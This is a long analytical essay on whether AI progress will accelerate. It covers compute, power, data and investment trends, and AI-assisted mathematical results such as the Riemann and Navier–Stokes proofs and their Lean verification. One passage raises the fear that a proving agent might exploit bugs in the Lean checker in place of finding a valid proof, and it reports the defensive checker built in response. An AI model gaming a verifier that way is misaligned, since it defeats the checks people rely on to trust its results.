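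Some forecasts of an explosion are still very short. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues report that Davidson's toy model gives about the same interval if better software alone can sustain the loop. The evidence on r and on the elasticity leaves these conditions about as uncertain as they were before METR's study. METR measured how much AI has sped up research so far, and a large speedup is compatible with an r above or below 1.

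### What to look for in 2027

The rival explanations predict different combinations of results, so a single figure such as staff uplift will not separate them.

| If companies report that … | … the likely explanation is |
|---|---|
| AI does more of the research, and efficiency improves ever faster even after allowing for new chips | The loop is sustaining itself |
| AI does more of the research, the pace levels off, and teams with extra compute pull ahead | Experiments are the limit |
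| AI does more of the research, the pace levels off, and extra compute helps little | Ideas are getting harder to find, or efficiency is near a ceiling |
| The pace levels off while people's time goes to tasks that AI cannot do | Human work is the limit |
| Efficiency improves ever faster, but performance on messy work does not | The acceleration is real but narrow |

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI research can feed on itself using only the abilities that improve algorithms. A narrow acceleration could produce a run of breakthroughs in mathematics and software while AI remained mediocre at management. They add that a narrow system might still discover a way for AI to learn efficiently on the job, which would quickly broaden the progress.

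To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need figures that companies mostly keep private. Tadepalli would start with how fast the cost of running a leading model at a fixed standard is falling. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. They found no public data on how much goes to running AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but the starting share is unknown, so the current share could still be small.

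Experiments would be the most direct way to measure the elasticity. A company could give randomly chosen teams more compute, more AI agents or both, and see which teams made more progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who choose between staff and compute every month.

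A year of good data could settle only some of these questions. If AI took over all the research and the first doubling took three months, the first three doublings would take eight months in total with r at 1.2, nine with r at 1, and 12 with r at 0.7. Outsiders could probably detect the gap between eight months and 12. The one-month gap between r at 1 and r at 1.2 separates steady growth from an explosion, but it would be hard to see in noisy figures, especially while companies keep adding chips.

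## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

The supply of chips matters even if AI never improves itself. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about ten-thousandfold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). By one estimate, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate still holds, they multiply the effect of training compute by about 2.7 a year, and the combined total, called effective compute, grows about 13-fold a year. More than half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) comes from training compute.

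Companies got most of the extra compute by spending more. The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rises 49%, and together these produce the fivefold growth. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow by only about 50% a year.

Longer training runs have also helped, but that will soon end. Runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, though it could be any time from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a company does better to wait for newer chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

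### Chips and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used in the leading training runs. The leading companies have sustained this faster growth by taking a larger share of the chips, which they cannot do forever.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's total kept tripling each year, a combined share of 20% would become 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects this to happen sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the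 world's compute by 2028* (2026), he says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two companies.

Memory is already scarce. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. If AI already takes half of the world's memory output, and its need for memory grows as fast as the computing power of new chips, taking the other half from phones and computers would cover only nine months of growth. After that, the industry would need new factories or chips that use less memory.

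Chip output is still climbing. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equal to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a common yardstick, which is more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025. Developers are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on leading models. So a company with an AI that can do research would probably find enough chips to run it. The shortage is a bigger problem for training the next, larger model.

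### Electricity and buildings

OpenAI's data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. One gigawatt is enough for about a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, so companies have to start now on most of the capacity they want in 2028.

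Microsoft disclosed an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it could not fill for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. Dylan Patel nonetheless thinks that electricity "will not be a problem" in the United States, and that logic chips and memory will be the limits by 2030. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of his views, puts the possible expansion of the power supply at 20 gigawatts a year, from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

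That is a lot of power by today's standards, but tripling capacity every year would soon use it up. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 11 gigawatts between them and tripled it each year, they would add 22 gigawatts in 2027 and 66 in 2028. They could build some of this abroad, and each generation of chips does more with the same amount of power. Still, power capacity seems unlikely to keep tripling beyond 2027. OpenAI itself seems to be planning for slower growth, since its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 would mean roughly doubling its capacity that year.

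The largest single sites are also growing more slowly than training runs. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the power of 3.7 million by January 2028, about two and a half times as much in a little over a year. To keep up the fivefold trend, developers would probably have to spread a training run over several sites.

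### Text and its substitutes

According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI has estimated that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. LeCun put nearly all the public text on the internet at only 20 to 30 trillion tokens.

The difference matters less than it seems. By a common rule of thumb, developers divide extra compute evenly between a larger network and more text, so a fivefold increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text. If compute grows fivefold each year, a company that trains on 30 trillion tokens today would need 300 trillion in just under three years. If LeCun is right, the text has nearly run out already, yet AI progress has not slowed.

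Developers have found substitutes for scarce text, such as better-filtered text, text written by AI, images and sound. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts at a task become training material, so the shortage is of tasks that can be scored reliably, which are scarce outside fields such as mathematics and programming. A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to make AI's progress uneven across fields than to stop it.

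### Investment and revenue

Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) lead the build-out. Their spending on buildings and equipment has grown 70% a year since the release of GPT-4 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars*. The cash their businesses bring in has grown by only 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated that, if these trends continued, the companies' combined spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already reached that point, while Microsoft would not until 2028. Beyond it, a company must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing its spending.

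With four Chinese companies included, total capital spending for 2026 is $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects it to grow 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

AI revenue is far smaller, but it has been growing faster. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put it at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. By late November, Anthropic was at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter.

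Annualised figures make a growing company's revenue look higher than it has been, because they multiply a recent month's sales. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share.

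How long investment exceeds revenue depends mostly on how fast revenue grows. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion in annual revenue for the whole generative AI industry. If investment starts at $957 billion and grows 60% a year, revenue would catch up in two and a half years by tripling annually, or in seven years by doubling annually. Revenue growing 50% a year would never catch up.

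Revenue doesn't have to match investment in the same year, because a data centre earns money for several years. Strategists at Goldman Sachs estimated that the five American companies would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Only part of what AI developers earn reaches those companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 59% of its revenue. At that rate, developers would have to earn about $500 billion a year to pay the cloud companies $300 billion, although the cloud companies also sell AI services themselves. From their November level, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $500 billion in just over a year if their revenue tripled annually, or in under two years if it doubled.

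Lenders have so far been willing to wait for revenue to catch up. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on $4.5 billion of unprotected debt. The arrangement suggests that money will not be the first input to run short, though The Information has reported the view that capital is now scarcer than compute. The arrangement also concentrates risk, because Broadcom profits from the chips and would also bear losses if Anthropic defaulted.

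Anthropic has promised to pay much more than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. After that first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue would have to grow by less than half to match that average, though the company has other costs too. Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected.

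### When investment would pass 3% of world output

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the nine companies' $957 billion is about 0.8% of it. If output grows 5% a year in dollar terms and investment grows at a rate g, the share after n years is

0.8% × ((1 + g) / 1.05)^n

| Year | g = 30% | g = 60% | g = 168% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
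| 2028 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| 2029 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 2030 | 1.9% | 4.3% | 34% |

If investment grows at TrendForce's rate of 60% a year, it will pass 1% of world output in 2027 and 3% in 2030. At 30% a year, it would not pass 3% until 2033. These figures are rough because they include some spending on things other than AI and leave out other companies that are building data centres.

The last column shows the rate needed for the world's supply of new computing power to quadruple every year, given that chips improve by 49% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would need roughly that rate to keep up their recent growth once they could no longer take a larger share of the supply from other companies. An economy like today's could not spend a third of its output on data centres, so by this arithmetic the two companies' compute growth has to slow before 2030.

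### Why the chances of AGI may fall after about 2030

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires. If each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that is enough, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year depends on how many tenfold increases occur that year. At recent rates, effective compute grows by about 1.1 tenfold increases a year, counting both training compute and better algorithms. If spending stopped growing and training compute rose only as fast as chips improved, the total would fall to about 0.6 a year.

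On these assumptions, the yearly chance of AGI would fall by about half. It would fall further if algorithms also improved more slowly, which is likely if researchers need ever more compute for their experiments. The change would be gradual because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips.

Some forecasts follow this pattern, rising quickly at first and then slowly. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's probability that an Automated Coder has arrived rises from 10% to 50% between June 2027 and January 2030, but does not reach 90% until October 2070. Brendan Halstead's takes two years to rise from 10% to 50% and another 21 to reach 90%. Slower growth in compute only partly explains the later slowdown, because the lack of an Automated Coder by 2030 would itself suggest that one is hard to build.

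### Revenue, automated research and the risk of a crash

The main reason to doubt a slowdown is that AI might pay for its own growth. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. Dylan Patel says running a model costs about $10–15 million per megawatt of computing capacity, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

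The growth of 2026 could also be a one-time spurt caused by coding agents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold. Anthropic warned investors in November that its own growth would slow, possibly sharply. If the leading companies kept tripling their revenue each year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, which You and Bye do not consider a reasonable forecast. Epoch AI's analysis of compute shares similarly concludes that investment could keep more than doubling each year only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. An AI that could do this would probably be close to AGI. Revenue may therefore postpone the slowdown by a few years, but it is a weak reason to expect compute to keep growing rapidly through the 2030s without AGI.

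Automated research is a stronger reason, because better algorithms don't require new power stations. Whether AI researchers could keep finding them with a nearly fixed stock of chips depends on how much the need to run experiments limits research, which is unsettled.

A financial crash could bring the slowdown forward. According to S&P Global (2026), investment booms end when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Analysts expect five companies to account for 52% of capital expenditure in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30% in 2025, so spending cuts at a few firms would affect the whole market. The International Monetary Fund has warned of instability if investment, borrowing and expected profits grow faster than productivity, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar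 warning, which The News International reported in *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

Existing chips would remain usable after a crash in AI investment. If investment halved in a single year but chips kept improving at the usual rate, companies would still add about three-quarters as much new computing power as the year before. Developers with long leases would be in more danger. Some of Anthropic's agreements, for example, may oblige it to pay for capacity it does not use. If a developer failed, its rivals could probably rent its data centres cheaply, but lenders would be slower to finance new ones.

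## What AI has done in mathematics, and what is expected next

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. A slump in investment would not undo its results there, since they came from models that companies have already trained. In July 2025, the best models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

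| Date | Result | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Set problems with known answers |
| Early 2026 | Minor conjectures, including some by Paul Erdős | Several models | Chose the problems |
| 20 May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problem and checked the proof |
| 1 August 2026 | Ten long-standing problems | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Chose the problems and wrote the papers with the model's help |
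| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | Newer unreleased OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents | Chose the versions to attempt, reassigned agents and passed ideas between groups |
| 6 October 2026 | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose about 4,000 problems and mostly gave one prompt for each |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Claude | One expert guided the model for months |

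The two most famous results, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, involved more human direction than the unit distance disproof or most of the October manuscripts. Either the hardest problems still need that direction, or companies put more effort into problems that will make the news.

Olympiad problems have short solutions that their setters already know. Eleven mathematicians tested whether AI could handle research by giving it a week to solve ten unpublished problems from their own work, whose answers it could not have found online. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist said that an unreleased model had probably solved at least five, after withdrawing a claim that it had solved a sixth.

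Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. These gave AI companies a large supply of precisely stated problems. Some had probably stayed open because few people had tried them, but Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about the unit distance problem.

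### Points at distance one

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. With four points, a square gives four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles joined along a side give five. Erdős wanted to know how fast this maximum grows as n increases.

A large square grid gives about 2n pairs, since nearly every point has one neighbour above it and one to its right. If one unit equals five grid steps instead, the grid gives about 6n pairs. Nearly every point then has 12 partners rather than four, because going three steps across and four up also covers a distance of exactly five. Well-chosen larger units give even more partners, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

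OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that exponent, the number of points must grow about 3 × 10^21-fold for the number of pairs per point to double. The result still refutes the conjecture, which concerned long-run growth. The true rate remains unknown, since the best upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

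Erdős's grid works because its points behave like a system of numbers that factorise into primes, and numbers with many factors give many lines of equal length in different directions. The model replaced that system with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter for points on a plane.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote a companion paper, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Later work has supported his answer. By August, people had written at least five papers that built on the disproof, including one showing that a well-known conjecture about adding and multiplying real numbers is false.

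### From ten results to Navier–Stokes

The August results covered problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. They included how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and how hard it is to solve a lattice problem related to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000 of model use. The Navier–Stokes proof, five weeks later, cost several million dollars.

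The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of as a collection of molecules. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water cannot, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing it. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, works against a blow-up by evening out the motion.

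The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest and is driven by an outside force. The official problem allows such a force but requires it to be smooth, because an infinitely strong force could easily produce infinite speed. The difficulty was to make the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction grow without limit while almost cancelling one another, so that the force needed to balance them stays smooth.

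OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people directed the work. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove a blow-up and others to disprove it. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other prize problems and gave them that solution. Staff used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

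The agents also started from a human strategy. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a blow-up by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows, but the combined force was rough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the missing step was making that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

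OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies seeing the work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

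### The October release

OpenAI tried its unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, a success rate of about 9%. Most took, on average, as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The many failures matter less when each attempt takes only a few hours and no mathematician has to be present.

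The effect varied by field. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who studies the mathematics of percolation, wrote that every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career was on the list. Number theory was affected much less. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, said that the release "made barely a dent" in the central problems of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, nonetheless called the release a watershed. He praised some "tremendous ideas" but found the papers atrociously written, with earlier work carelessly credited. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers over a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

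### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. There are 25 among the first 100 numbers, but only 78,498 among the first million. A smooth formula predicts these counts well. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000.

Roughly, the Riemann hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. If you count up to a trillion, whose square root is a million, an exact version of the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million. Checking ever larger numbers could never prove the hypothesis, because the error might exceed the limit at a number larger than any checked.

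Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The points where the function equals zero control the error in the formula for primes. Some zeros lie at the negative even numbers and barely affect the error. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of exactly one half. A zero anywhere else would make the primes less evenly spread.

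In August 2026, Claude made progress on a problem about primes related to the Riemann hypothesis, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. The proof came three months later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s as of July, and were still expecting it around 2035 when it came. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

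Alpöge wrote that he steered Claude towards combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A result in OpenAI's October release helped to produce Claude's result within six weeks. It revived a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on an easier version of the hypothesis, and it is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November.

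### How anyone can check 17 million lines

A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, which human experts review.) The certificate rests on four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared.

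Lean code can state a different theorem from the one intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The example uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. It is false because the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero.

OpenAI's October release shows why this test matters. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might have assumed so. The test was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes about a line and was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had also described it in a journal more than a year earlier. By contrast,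 the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups.

**Does the code compile?** Lean must be able to process every file without an error. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could judge the proof only after the company lent him a far larger machine. Dozens of people reported that the Riemann proof compiled. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

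Code this long could redefine a term and so prove a different theorem under the right name. To check for this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the result it is meant to prove.

**Is every step valid?** A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. AI found several such bugs in 2026, and some people feared that an agent told to prove a theorem would exploit one instead of finding a valid proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. He still built a new checker, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory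 is sound. He had only just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). His checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes. Lean's own kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages also accepted it.

Sutherland ran his checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, which would be a weakness on its own, but others have repeated them. Because so many people and programs reached the same answer, an error is less likely than in most long proofs that only people have read. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in 1983, for example, but one case was incomplete and took two more decades to finish.

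Benjamin Friedman of the University of Quebec in Montreal accepts such results but points out that trusting Lean is still an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he does not know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians do not know that many of the theorems they use are true, since few have read every proof they rely on, though until now somebody had usually understood each part of those proofs.

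### What a checked proof leaves out

Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered it. Brian Conrad, whose former student Alessandro Masullo is working on a separate proof without AI, told the *New York Times* that this was "frankly completely outrageous". Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, which he wrote as Persiflage (2026). He argued that Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash, and concluded that the work on RH can now begin.

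The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that work to take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether its ideas are new or its steps necessary. It doesn't show which of the 17 million lines contain the reason the theorem is true, or which steps would work on another problem. Mathematicians wanted to learn those things from a proof more than they wanted the answer, since most already believed the hypothesis.

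Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a practical reason to care whether people understand AI's work. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) imagines an AI that designs a huge fusion power plant using principles nobody has thought of before. The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but he points out that a theorem holds only within a model, and someone must judge whether the model fits the real plant. People could leave that judgment to AI too, which Sahai calls a serious position, but they would then be making enormous decisions for reasons that no human community understands.

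### Asking questions and opening fields

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord says he thinks that even perfect automation of proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, and few miss it now that computers do it. Software later took over much of the rearranging of equations. Ord regards proof as the next activity in this series, and asking the right questions and inventing new fields as deeper work beyond it.

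His argument for the first is based on counting. The number of possible mathematical statements grows exponentially with their length, and those that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. If a line holds 60 characters chosen from 50 symbols, there are about 10^102 possible lines, compared with roughly 10^80 particles. Most of the lines would be gibberish, but a machine that settled a million statements a second until the last stars burned out, perhaps 100 trillion years from now, would get through only about 3 × 10^27 and would almost certainly never reach the unit distance problem.

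Ord adds that a good question already contains most of the information in its answer. If a conjecture takes 200 bits to write down, learning whether it is true adds only one more. But this measures the length of an answer, not the difficulty of finding it. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and it took 167 years to learn whether it was true.

Ord thinks new fields matter even more, because they let people ask questions that nobody could have put into words before. Before the 17th century, nobody could ask for the variance of a distribution, because probability theory did not exist. In the 19th century, mathematicians began to study curved spaces, spaces with more than three dimensions, and fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of these subjects to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

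He wrote this in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs. In March, Tao had said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seemed to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. From early accounts, the Riemann proof looks more like a new connection. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So AI has helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, but no one has shown that it can found a new field. Ord can reply that Riemann posed the problem, and that people also chose every other problem in the table.

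But the counting argument shows less about AI than it first seems to. A long proof consists of intermediate statements, and a person or an AI must choose each one from the same immense number of possibilities. Breitner's checker processed about 1.5 million definitions, lemmas and similar items for the Riemann proof, including those from Mathlib. Claude could not have found useful statements by trying every possibility, so it must already be able to pick out good ones, at least when it has a goal.

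The difference may lie in the goal. A training program can reward a model for choosing a lemma that leads to the theorem, but nothing comparable exists for a new field. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Jeremy Avigad (2026), a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with the lecture in which Riemann founded the modern geometry of curved spaces. In 1853 Riemann offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three possible topics, and Gauss reportedly picked the one for which Riemann was least prepared. The lecture appeared in print in 1868, and Einstein needed its ideas decades later. Avigad credits a colleague, Matthew Ballard, with the observation that reinforcement learning could not have graded Riemann's decisions, because the benefits were too diffuse and too distant. This fits Narayanan's prediction that people will keep the work that nobody can specify precisely.

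Mathematicians who have worked with AI disagree about how original it is. Avigad wrote in early October that every open problem AI had solved was one it could solve by combining available techniques. Eleven days earlier, Sahai had written that the systems he worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. He gave no examples, so his report is hard to assess. The unit distance proof shows how both men could be right, because it combined old techniques in a way that was new enough to surprise specialists and useful enough for others to build on.

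Ord allows that AI may acquire the two higher skills very quickly. Anyone who expects AI to surpass top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks by 2028 must expect this. Good evidence that AI had these skills would be a definition or question it produced that many mathematicians chose to work on. Such evidence might take years to recognise, though papers that build on AI's ideas are already a faint sign.

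### What mathematicians expect

Few of these writers expect people to keep competing with AI at proving theorems. Tao hopes for what he calls Math 2.0, in which AI tools sustain the community of mathematicians and help it apply mathematical understanding to practical problems. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) blames the field's present state on too much emphasis on having AI solve open problems. Avigad is more drawn to the problems themselves, and wants mathematicians to use AI to attempt harder ones and to think more about which are worth solving.

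Calegari expects mathematicians to have plenty of work but fears that they will abandon it. He points to the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Most of the field lost interest once the classification was announced, although rich questions remained. A few mathematicians have since been writing a clearer version of the proof. Calegari thinks many fields now need a similar effort, and that mathematicians must also look for new questions instead of declaring a subject finished. He hopes that AI will free people from narrow technical specialities.

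Sahai expects the demand for mathematicians to grow. He pictures research groups spending a term or a year working to understand one set of ideas from an AI, with an AI's help. Ord values this kind of explanation but thinks it would feel like a demotion to mathematicians, whereas choosing questions and founding fields would feel more like a promotion. That promotion would last only as long as AI remained worse than people at those things. Sahai's plan could work even if AI were better at everything, because people would still want to understand its ideas, but someone would have to be willing to pay for it.

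Forecasters now expect other famous problems to be solved. P versus NP, another of the prize problems, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz considers the jump an overreaction, although he also thinks 5% was too low. The traders had some reason to distrust earlier cautious forecasts, since superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another prize problem would be solved in 2026.

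### Papers, conferences and jobs

Universities and journals have long treated a proof as evidence that its author is a good mathematician. That evidence is much weaker now that a single prompt may produce a proof. OpenAI's October papers name only the company as author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. The company argued in August that putting human names on an AI-generated proof would misrepresent who did the work.

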